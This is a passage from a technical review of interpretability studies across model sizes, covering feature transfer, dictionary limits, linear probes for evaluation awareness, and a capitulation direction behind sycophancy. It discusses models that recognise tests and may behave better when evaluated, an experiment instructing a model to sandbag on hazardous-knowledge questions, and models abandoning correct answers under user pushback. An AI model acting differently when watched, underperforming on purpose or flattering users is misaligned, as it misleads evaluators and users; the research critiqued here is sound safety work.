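Individual features transferred better between models than whole dictionaries. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. The probes were about as accurate as ones trained on the 160M model directly. Directions that switch the reply to another language also transferred between the two Gemma models, but only for some languages. In one group of languages the transferred direction worked nearly as well as a native one, and in the other it hardly worked. Languages that are more common in text tended to transfer better, which fits the theories in which models learn rare features last. It also fits the explanation that a map trained on ordinary web text sees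 too little of the rarer languages to translate them well.

To find out what kinds of features transfer, Chen and colleagues sorted the entries of a GPT-2 dictionary into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They classed entries that fired on every version as structural and entries that fired on only some as semantic. Structural entries mostly transferred well, while semantic entries tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings.

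That is a plausible idea, but this experiment can't test it directly. The entries came from the smaller model, so none could be unique to the larger model. A failure shows that a feature of the smaller model has no good counterpart under the map. A direct test would translate the larger model's dictionary into the smaller model and examine which entries no longer work. It would also need more than one pair of GPT-2 models.

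One way to test whether the small model represents sarcasm is to translate its activations with the upward map and then apply the large model's sarcasm detector. This is equivalent to using a linear probe on the small model, but it requires no labelled text. If the detector works, the small model contains the feature in readable form. If it fails, the feature may still be present, because training the map minimises the error over all the activations and may lose a faint direction. A probe trained on labelled examples in the small model is a better way to confirm that the feature is missing.

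Researchers can also train a separate dictionary for each model and match the entries afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared by different models. Matching entries by when they fire works at any width.

A feature may look new in the larger model because that model's dictionary divides it more finely. If the 410M model has one entry for all sarcasm and the 6.9B model has five equally common entries for different kinds, each will have a correlation of about 0.45 with the single entry. At the cut-off of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues used for checkpoints, all five would look new, and the 410M model's entry would seem to have disappeared.

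### Dictionary size and luck

Training a separate dictionary for each model also introduces a threshold, because the limited number of entries go to the features that reduce the reconstruction error most. How much a feature reduces the error depends on how often it occurs and on the square of its strength. At the strengths in the sarcasm example, the feature removes only about 2% as much error in the 410M model (0.15²) as in the 6.9B model (1.0²). It would have to occur about 44 times as often in the smaller model to reduce the error equally. So a feature that strengthens gradually with model size can be missing from the smaller model's dictionary and present in the larger model's, even if both dictionaries work as intended.

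Making the dictionaries equal doesn't remove the problem, because researchers can reasonably match either the total number of entries or the number per dimension. With 32,768 entries each, the 70M model would have 64 entries per dimension and the 6.9B model only 8. With 64 per dimension each, the 6.9B model would have eight times as many entries as the 70M model, and so more room for rare features. A researcher who finds a threshold should check that it stays at the same model size with larger dictionaries.

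Crosscoders have similar limits. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced each reserved part from 5% of the dictionary to 1% or 3%, the crosscoder still found Qwen's general feature for Communist Party positions but missed some narrower ones, such as those for Taiwan and Hong Kong. In their simulations, every type of crosscoder learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones. If training stops early, a crosscoder may therefore miss features that distinguish the larger model.

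Which features a crosscoder finds also depends partly on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% version with three random seeds. The general Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, while Llama's American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese political features appeared in two. The two language models didn't change between runs, so the differences came entirely from training the crosscoder.

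A detection rate of two in three is low enough to create false thresholds. Suppose three model sizes all have a sarcasm feature, and a researcher trains one dictionary on each. If each dictionary has a two-in-three chance of finding the feature, they will miss it in only the smallest model 15% of the time, and in only the two smallest another 7%. So about one time in five, a feature that all three models have would seem to appear at a particular size. Training several dictionaries per model would reveal the problem, and takes much less compute than training several language models.

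### A crosscoder for a whole family

The natural tool for following a feature across sizes would be one crosscoder trained on several models of a suite at once. It would give each entry a norm at every size, as the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues did for 32 checkpoints. A brief literature search found no study that has done this. The nearest work is *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which covers Pythia models from 14M to 1B. It apparently uses a separate crosscoder for each model, and it examines how entries interact, not which models have them. Its results were very similar across sizes, which suggests that crosscoders behave consistently over that range.

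Joining more models would make the competition for entries worse, though. With six sizes, a feature that all of them have would bring up to six times the benefit of one that only the largest has. The features whose first appearance a researcher most wants to locate would therefore be the most likely to have no entry.

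## Evaluation awareness and a disputed power law

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use (deployment). Two studies have used linear probes to track it across several model families, and they disagree about whether it grows with model size. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than with real users.

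Both studies look for a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from deployment prompts. This is narrower than the name "evaluation awareness" suggests, because a model can have such a direction without representing that it is being tested. For example, the test prompts may use different words.

### The method the two studies share

The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It starts from 203 pairs of short prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, but one ends with the answer that fits a test and the other with the answer that fits deployment. The answers are the letters A and B. At each layer, the researcher averages the activations at the answer token for each group and takes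 the difference, scaled to length 1:

v = (mean test − mean deployment) / ‖mean test − mean deployment‖

The researcher then applies v to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half are test prompts and half deployment prompts. Each prompt's score is the average of a·v over its tokens, where a is a token's activations. The researcher calculates the AUROC of these scores for each layer.

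The probe can't memorise the labels of the 400 prompts, even in a wide model, because v doesn't depend on those labels. But v comes from single letters that answer a yes-or-no question, and the test applies it to every token of quite different text. A low AUROC could therefore mean that v transfers badly, even if the model represents the distinction well.

In the 70B model, layer 23 of 80 gave an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer using the same SAD prompts, so 0.816 is somewhat inflated, but not by enough to explain the difference from the controls.

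### A power law across four families

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to what they count as 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The families were Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For each model they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, and they report that this distance follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

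|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ c·N^α

This would be a very orderly form of gradual emergence, and they propose using it to forecast larger models. The text gives no value for α and no measure of fit. The power law also can't hold indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. For instance, if the distance were 0.10 at 0.27B and 0.32 at 70B, the curve would reach 0.5 at about 600 billion parameters.

The paper names only ten models in the four families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS. The count of 15 may include some of the Qwen 2.5 models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested and then left out of the main analysis. They excluded Qwen because its smaller models scored unusually high, which they attributed to contamination (test material in the training data). An abstract in their online post still describes the project as a study of the Qwen and Llama families.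 Dropping a family partly because its results don't fit the trend makes the trend look more regular than it is.

### More sizes within each family

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back to the analysis and studied 11 models: six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek also asked each model directly whether each SAD prompt came from a test or from deployment. In the table, depth is the position of the best layer, where 1 is the last layer.

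| Model | Best layer's AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
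| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

The scores don't resemble a power law. As model size increases, Qwen's scores rise, drop and partly recover, while Gemma 2's fall throughout, and a 1B model has the highest score. Some of the variation in Qwen is probably noise, since an AUROC near 0.75 on 200 prompts of each kind has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way. The differences between 0.711, 0.730 and 0.754 are too small to mean much. The drop from 3B to 7B is harder to attribute to noise, and the fall of 0.17 across Gemma 2 is well outside the margin.

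Manek notes that the probes generally do better than the models' own answers and concludes that the internal representation is often stronger than its expression. But the probes were scored by AUROC and the answers by accuracy, which are on different scales. If the probe scores form two bell curves of equal width, Gemma 2 9B's AUROC of 0.660 corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 0.62, close to the 0.610 its answers reached. For Gemma 2 2B the limit is about 0.69, and its answers were more accurate than that. The gap does look real in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, which had the family's best probes but answered at chance. It is less clear in Llama 3.2 1B, because only 60% of that model's answers could be scored.

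The answers also come from a single wording of the question. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to classify whole conversations in this way and found that using a fixed set of questions could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with using questions chosen for that model.

### Is Qwen contaminated?

Manek ran two checks on the SAD prompts. In one, each model was given the first 60% of a prompt and had to continue it. The overlap with the real ending was low for all 11 models, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so none seems to have memorised the prompts word for word.

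The other check compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on the SAD prompts and on similar prompts from another part of the dataset. Familiar text should have lower perplexity. Every model had higher perplexity on the SAD prompts, by a factor of 1.2 to 6.3, which Manek takes as evidence against contamination. That follows only if the two sets are equally hard for a model that has seen neither. If the SAD prompts are harder, contamination could lower the factor from 3 to 1.5, and the result would still look like evidence against contamination. Qwen's factors, from 1.2 to 2.1, are on average the lowest of the three families. The checks make verbatim memorisation unlikely but don't rule out milder familiarity, as Manek acknowledges.

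### Why the studies disagree

Qwen 2.5 is the only model family the studies share, and their results for it largely agree. In an appendix, Chaudhary and colleagues report that Qwen's scores don't rise with size and that its best layers tend to be late, except in the 32B model, where the best is layer 2. Manek's depth of 0.03 for that model also corresponds to layer 2. So the dispute is more about whether Qwen belongs in the analysis, and whether Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 behave differently from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, than about the measurements.

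Chaudhary and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They found that changing the template around the prompt substantially changed GPT-OSS-20B's score. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations as test or deployment. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. A change in how developers tuned one generation could therefore affect the score more than a tenfold change in size.

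Pooling families adds to the problem. Among the models that Chaudhary and colleagues name, all those below 3 billion parameters are Gemma 3 models and the only one above 27 billion is a Llama, so a trend from the smallest to the largest partly reflects differences between Google's training and Meta's. Gemma 3 is the only family with more than two sizes, and the researchers describe its 27B model as an outlier. Two sizes are a poor guide to the trend even within one family. Among the 15 possible pairs of Manek's six Qwen models, the larger model scores higher in seven and lower in eight.

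The studies also treat reversed directions differently. Suppose a model's layers have AUROCs of 0.45, 0.20, 0.62 and 0.58. Chaudhary and colleagues would choose the second layer because its AUROC is farthest from 0.5, at a distance of 0.30, although its direction ranks the prompts the wrong way round. Manek takes the highest AUROC, and so would choose the third layer, at 0.62. Gemma 2 27B, which scored 0.586, might therefore have a strongly reversed layer that this method missed, in which case the decline in Gemma 2 would be partly a change of sign.

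It is also unclear which class should score higher. Manek builds v to point from deployment towards test but counts deployment as the positive class, so a high AUROC means that deployment prompts score higher on the "test" direction. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, since v comes from answer tokens and the scores are averages over whole prompts. This is fair, but if v captured a general sense of being tested, test prompts should score higher.

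Taking the best layer's result favors deeper models because they have more layers to choose from, but this bias is too small here to create a power law. With 200 prompts of each kind and independent layers, the best distance for an absent feature would average about 0.06 in a model with 18 layers and 0.08 in one with 80.

### When the best layer moves

Manek considers the main finding to be the shift in the depth of the best layer, which is near the end of the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models and near the start of the 14B and 32B ones. Manek cautiously suggests that this may be because larger models recognise the context of a prompt in earlier layers and in a more abstract form.

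The earliest layers are a surprising place to find an abstract concept. Manek reads activations before each layer's attention step and numbers the layers from 1. In the 14B model, which has 48 layers, a depth of 0.021 is layer 1, where the activations are still the fixed vectors for individual tokens. The activation at the answer token therefore depends only on whether the answer is A or B. Nguyen and colleagues balanced the two letters so that they would cancel, but they can't cancel exactly across 203 pairs because 203 is odd. The remainder, scaled to length 1, points along the difference between the vectors for "A" and "B", which contains no information about tests. It could still reach 0.754 if the words common in test prompts happen to lie nearer to one letter. If the code counts layers from 0, the activations have already passed through one layer, and this objection is weaker.

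The jump in depth may also exaggerate the change inside the model. Suppose the AUROC peaks twice in each model, once in an early layer and once in a late one. In the 3B model the early peak is 0.74 and the late peak is 0.79, while in the 14B model they are 0.75 and 0.74. The best layer would move from late in the network to early because the late peak fell by 0.05, which is about the margin of error. Picking the highest-scoring layer can make a small change look large, much as a detection gate does.

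A moving peak matters most to anyone who probes a fixed layer. Manek's tables list only the best layer's score, but a simple assumption shows the danger. If the AUROC were 0.55 everywhere except near the best layer, probes at fixed depths in Qwen 2.5 would report:

| Layer probed | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer (measured) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
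| Near the end (depth 0.97) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Near the start (depth 0.02–0.03) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A third of the way (depth 0.33) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The early probe would show a threshold between 7B and 14B. The late probe would show a feature that appears at 1.5B and vanishes above 3B, and the probe a third of the way through would find it only in the smallest model. Real curves are surely smoother, but the best-layer scores show none of these patterns. Publishing the score at every layer would let readers check for them.

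### Format, training data and use

Other experiments suggest that directions of this kind often reflect a prompt's format. Test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions and deployment prompts casual requests, so a probe can separate them by format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) controls for this by presenting each type of prompt in both benchmark and casual formats. Nayan and colleagues found that the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B's own classifications fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on prompts from that design. The SAD prompts have no such control, so a rise with size could mean that larger models represent format more clearly.

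The cues that models use to recognize a test may change with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six models explain why a prompt looked like a test. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by models with 12 to 14 billion. A model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its answer. If they do match here, a single curve plotting evaluation awareness against model size would combine measurements of different features.

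Both scaling studies rely on SAD alone, so their results may not carry over to other prompts either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that one contrast direction reached an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but each direction's median across four benchmarks was between 0.45 and 0.56. That paper's task was to predict when a model would emit a certain marker, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those from the scaling studies.

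Neither study's curve can be attributed to model size, because the models within each family weren't all trained on the same data with the same recipe. Llama 3.2 1B, which has the highest score, may have retained the direction from the larger model it was pruned from.

Neither study tests whether the models use the direction, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues told the 70B model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, then tried to undo this by adding the direction to its activations. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Singh and Chaudhary had more success changing models' verdicts on whether a prompt was a test. Pushing against the direction in the four best layers flipped 16–26% of verdicts in models of up to 8 billion parameters and 39–41% in the 12B and 14B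 models. A random push might also flip some verdicts, since it fixed some errors in the binding experiment on Pythia-1.4B. Singh and Chaudhary also used the same push strength in every model, so if some models have longer activations than others, the push was weaker relative to the activations in those models.

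## A direction for giving in to pushback, tested in eight models

In the preprint *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, independent researchers Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, which means abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. It is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They asked whether a direction in a model's activations reveals, before the model replies, that it is about to capitulate, and whether that direction appears only in larger models. Unlike the two studies of evaluation awareness, theirs also tested whether models use the direction and fixed in advance the score that would count as finding it.

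### Matched questions and a gate fixed in advance

They started from 568 trivia questions and kept, for each model, the ones it answered correctly. The user then objected and the model answered again. There were four types of objection, each with five wordings: plain doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), claims of authority, emotional appeals, and appeals to what other people think. Every question got one wording of each type, the same for all models. A language model classified the second answers as flips (the model switched to a wrong answer), holds (it repeated the right one), or abandonments (it committed to no answer). They left out the abandonments.

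The direction comes from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer. Models may flip more on questions they barely know, so comparing all flips with all holds could yield a direction for difficulty. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used only matched questions, which produced at least one flip and one hold, and averaged the differences within each:

v = (1/m) Σ_q (mean flip_q − mean hold_q)

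Here m is the number of matched questions. To score a question's episodes, they refitted v without that question (leave-one-question-out). *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows why this matters. In one model, with 52 episodes from 13 questions, a direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the episodes used to fit it and 0.53 on held-out questions. Activations in that model have 1,536 dimensions, which is enough to separate almost any 52 points.

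A model passed the gate if its best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.70 and also beat a shuffled-label null. To compute the null, they shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times, repeated the whole procedure each time, and set the threshold two standard deviations above the average result. They pre-registered these rules, publishing them before collecting data. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to distinguish prompts that contained an objection from prompts that didn't.

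### A step in one family and a climb in the other

| Model | Matched questions | AUROC at best layer | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail |
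| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass |

The positive control scored 1.000 in every model.

In Qwen, AUROC itself rises by 0.16 between 3B and 7B, so the gate didn't create the jump. Any gate between 0.64 and 0.72 would give the same onset. In Llama, however, lowering the gate to 0.65 would move the onset from 8B to 3B. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the jump as specific to Qwen. For both families, they claim only that a usable direction appears somewhere between 3B and 7–8B.

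The new study gives no margins of error for the AUROCs. Its 75 matched questions supply about 300 episodes, so a score near 0.70 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 either way, and a difference between two models by roughly 0.09. Qwen's jump is larger than that, but its drop at 14B and Llama's rise from 3B to 8B are not. The earlier study also gives some idea of how much the scores vary. With fewer questions and one wording per type, Qwen-1.5B scored 0.582 at layer 5 and Llama-1B scored 0.548 at layer 10. In the new study, their best layers are 23 and 13.

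The pre-registration named only four of the models (Qwen 1.5B and 7B, and Llama 1B and 8B), so the shape of both curves depends on models added later. The Llama sizes also aren't independent of each other. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model at the top of this curve, so Llama's climb may show how much of a direction survives pruning.

### Whether a failed gate means absence

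Every model except Qwen-0.5B beat its shuffled-label threshold, which suggests that a weak signal exists below the gate. The evidence is decent for Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-3B and Llama-3B, which cleared their thresholds by about 0.05. Llama-1B cleared its threshold by only 0.010, and Aamir and Bin Adil report that changing the order in which the code processed questions moved thresholds by up to 0.02. The thresholds also seem to be calculated for a single layer, while the reported score is the best from many layers.

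A weak signal is hard to reconcile with their description of each failure as a "measured absence", which they base on the positive control. The control is a very easy feature to detect because a prompt with an objection is longer and has an extra turn. The earlier study concedes that length and format account for much of what the control direction detects. The control's score of 1.000 therefore shows that the code works, but not that the procedure would find a faint feature.

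A more informative control would plant a signal of known strength and measure how strong it must be to be detected. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) does this for an unrelated negative result. Its test did not detect a planted signal of half a standard deviation but did detect one of a full standard deviation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also requires its measuring tool to recover planted signals before it reports that a signal is absent. For capitulation, a researcher could add a small fixed vector to the activations of flip episodes in Llama-1B and increase it until the model passed the gate.

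With fewer matched questions, the signal has to be stronger to pass the gate. Suppose capitulation separates flips from holds by 1.5 standard deviations in two models, and the activations vary randomly in 100 dimensions. A perfectly known direction would score 0.86 in both. If each matched question has one flip and three holds, a direction fitted on 75 questions in one model would score about 0.79 on held-out data and pass, while a direction fitted on 17 questions in the other would score about 0.69 and fail, even though the feature is equally strong in both.

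This is mainly a problem for Qwen-0.5B, which Aamir and Bin Adil call underpowered. The three Llama models have 84 matched questions each, so sample size can't explain why the smaller two score lower. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest low statistical power as a possible cause of Qwen's drop at 14B, but sample size explains little of that drop either. In the example, going from 75 questions to 61 lowers the score by only about 0.01.

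Other researchers have found signs of sycophancy in small models using different designs. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-3-4B that distinguished capitulation from resistance with 99.6% accuracy. However, their examples appear to include the model's second reply, and a capitulating reply often starts with an apology, which is easy to detect. Their interventions are stronger evidence. Pushing selected attention heads away from the sycophancy direction cut flips in Llama-3.2-3B from 51.7% to 25.0%, compared with 42.7% for random pushes to the heads and 44.2% for pushing a whole layer's activations. A 3B model may therefore have a usable direction in its attention heads, which Aamir and Bin Adil's main test doesn't cover. Aamir and Bin Adil also scanned individual heads and found nothing in that model, but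 they read the heads before the reply.

Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, traces sycophancy to one weight matrix in ten of eleven models with 1B to 14B parameters. Probes in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) exceeded 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.710 here, on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. Whether a model passes a gate of 0.70 evidently depends a good deal on the prompts and on where the researcher reads the activations.

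### A direction for the wording of the objection

The matched design removes differences between questions but adds a difference in wording. Each question appears only once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always come after different types of objection. If plain doubt causes more flips than emotional appeals, a direction that only recognises plain doubt will predict flips.

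The published counts suggest that this could matter a lot. In Qwen-7B, 64 questions produced a flip under just one of these two types, and in 49 of them (77%) that type was plain doubt, so someone who knew only the wording could pick out the flip 77% of the time. The equivalent figure is 77% for Qwen-14B and 70% for Llama-8B, where emotional appeals were the more effective type. It is between 50% and 64% for four of the five models that failed the gate, and 71% for the fifth, Qwen-1.5B. These figures cover two of the four types, so they aren't the AUROC of a wording detector, but they follow the main results closely enough to be a concern. The shuffled-label null doesn't rule out a wording effect, because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and outcome.

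Aamir and Bin Adil recognise the problem. They found that attention heads in the first layer of Qwen-7B, which can hardly represent an upcoming decision, often separated flips from holds. As a check, they fitted a new direction within each type of objection. This holds the type constant but no longer compares flips and holds on the same question. The new directions were all at least slightly similar to one another and to the original, which wouldn't happen if the original detected only wording. But the similarity between types in Qwen-7B was as low as 0.10, where 1 means identical, so wording could still account for part of the score. Asking each question several times with different wordings of one type of objection would allow a cleaner comparison.

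### Removing the direction

To find out whether the direction contributes to capitulation, Aamir and Bin Adil removed it. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces the activations x at every layer with

x − (x·v̂)v̂

This leaves the model unable to use that direction anywhere. They compared flip rates with and without the ablation on questions not used to fit the direction, counting only those the model initially answered correctly in both conditions.

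| | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the direction | 0.632 | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| Questions compared | 97 | 150 | 177 |
| Flip rate before ablation | 24.0% | 17.8% | 21.2% |
| Change in percentage points | −2.1 | −4.8 | +1.4 |
| 95% interval | −5.9 to +2.1 | −8.3 to −1.2 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

In Qwen-7B, the ablation prevented about a quarter of flips, and abandonments didn't increase in their place. This is reasonable evidence that the direction contributes to giving in in that model, though about three quarters of flips still occurred. The ablation had no detectable effect in the other two models.

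Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction clears the gate predicts whether removing it matters. Three ablations are too few to establish that, and the reduction in flips doesn't grow steadily with the margin. Removing the direction that failed the gate lowered flips by 2.1 points, while removing the one that barely passed went with a small increase. The interval for Qwen-1.5B also includes a cut of 4.8 points, so removing its direction could have had the same effect in points as in Qwen-7B. A cut matching Qwen-7B's in relative terms would be about 6.5 points, just outside the interval. The contrast between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is better supported, but these models differ in family as well as in AUROC.

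The Llama-8B result has another weakness. With the software needed for the ablation, the model fell into repetitive loops on 13% of episodes, whether or not the ablation was applied, compared with under 1% with the main experiment's software. Qwen-14B would have been a fourth case. It passed the gate, so the pre-registration required its ablation, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the run under a spending limit they had also set in advance.

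They used Qwen-1.5B as the negative control, but removing a random direction from Qwen-7B itself would be a better one, since it would show how much any ablation disturbs that model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) includes this kind of control. In a 160M-parameter model, it compares removing a direction that marks repeated words with removing a random direction and removing one fitted to shuffled labels. Removing the real direction made the model's behaviour worse, although the hypothesis predicted an improvement. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could read a signal in Gemma even on new kinds of prompts, but steering the model along the probe's direction didn't reliably change its choices.

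### When pushback corrects mistakes

Pushback can also lead a model to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that it would destroy more correct answers than it repaired at every size. They were wrong about the larger models:

| | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 17.9% | 31.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% | 15.1% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 31.9% |
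| Wrong answers repaired | 3.6% | 7.9% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 22.9% | 9.7% | 17.8% | 33.3% |
| Ratio | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The ratio falls smoothly in both families, while Qwen's AUROC is flat and then jumps. Aamir and Bin Adil infer that the two changes aren't the same phenomenon. They are probably right, but the ratio is a poor measure to compare with the capitulation direction, because most of the ratio's decline comes from the second row. Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-7B lose correct answers at almost the same rate, but Qwen-7B repairs wrong ones five times as often. A model can repair an answer only if it can produce the right one, and larger models can do that for more questions. The direction concerns flips, whose rate rises and then falls with size in both families.

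*Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports a smoother trend, in which resistance to sycophancy grows roughly with the logarithm of model size in Qwen models from 2B to 14B. But those models come from three generations, and two 4B models from different generations differ by a factor of two on the paper's measure.

### Rounding, labels and hundreds of heads

Number formats can change the outcomes researchers are trying to predict. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model in bf16 and fp16, about one episode in ten got a different label than in 32-bit arithmetic. They therefore ran everything in 32-bit, which limited them to models of up to about 14B parameters.

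This effect varies between models. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared bf16 and fp16 outputs with random sampling turned off. The text differed on 82% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B and on all of them in the 1.5B and 7B models. Most differences in wording don't change the answer, but 19% of the 3B model's answers to a set of maths problems changed between right and wrong. A comparison of model sizes in a 16-bit format could therefore partly reflect how sensitive each model is to rounding.

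Labelling errors can also distort the curve. The judge agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of 200 episodes, all from Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B. If a judge mislabelled a tenth of flips and a tenth of holds at random, a true AUROC of 0.72 would fall to about 0.68. A judge that made more mistakes on small models' replies could make a threshold appear where there is none.

The comparison between types of pushback also depends on whether abandonments are counted. In Qwen-1.5B, plain doubt caused significantly more flips than emotional appeals, but when Aamir and Bin Adil counted abandonments as well, emotional appeals had the higher rate, though not significantly. Many apparent abandonments were replies to the framing of the objection. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might answer that it has no friends. Such replies made up 98.6% of abandonments in Qwen-0.5B and 50.0%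 in Llama-3B, so the raw abandonment rate doesn't measure the same thing in every model.

The scan of attention heads shows how a null threshold can reverse a trend with model size. The smallest model has 336 heads and the largest has 1,920, and a model with more heads is more likely to have one that scores well by luck. To correct for this, Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the best score among all heads in each of 200 shuffles and required a real head to beat 95% of those scores. Qwen-3B, Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B passed this test. But the pre-registered gate also required a head to exceed its own average under shuffling by two standard deviations, and some heads' shuffled scores varied so widely that this was nearly impossible. The best head in Qwen-7B scored 0.840, which was above the corrected threshold of 0.821 but below its own threshold of 0.924.

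Only Qwen-3B passed the full gate, by 0.006, so the feature would seem to appear at 3B and disappear in every larger model. Aamir and Bin Adil report both the pre-registered and the corrected verdicts, and recommend dropping the individual thresholds in future scans.

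## How many model sizes and training runs the distinction needs

The scores for the capitulation direction jump in Qwen and climb gradually in Llama, but the Qwen curve has only five points and the Llama curve only three, and each point is a single trained model. How much such curves can show depends on the gaps between model sizes and on how much the scores would vary between training runs at the same size.

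### A smooth curve between two sizes

Suppose a feature's strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows a smooth S-shaped curve, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

strength = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log₁₀N − log₁₀1.67) / 0.1))

The curve is centred at 1.67 billion parameters, and the 0.1 sets its width. For five Pythia sizes it gives:

| Model | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
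| Strength | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A researcher who skipped the 1.4B model would see the strength jump from 0.10 to 0.90 between neighbouring sizes and would probably report a threshold. With that model included, the rise looks like a steep climb. It takes a 2.75-fold increase in size, and many neighbouring Pythia sizes are 2 to 2.6 times apart, so most of such a rise can happen between one model and the next.

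Testing more model sizes can show that an apparent jump is gradual, but it can never show that a rise is instantaneous. A threshold claim is therefore always relative to the sizes tested. Data can support the claim that a feature's strength goes from 0.10 to 0.90 within a 2.8-fold increase in size, but not the stronger claim that the feature appears at 2.8B.

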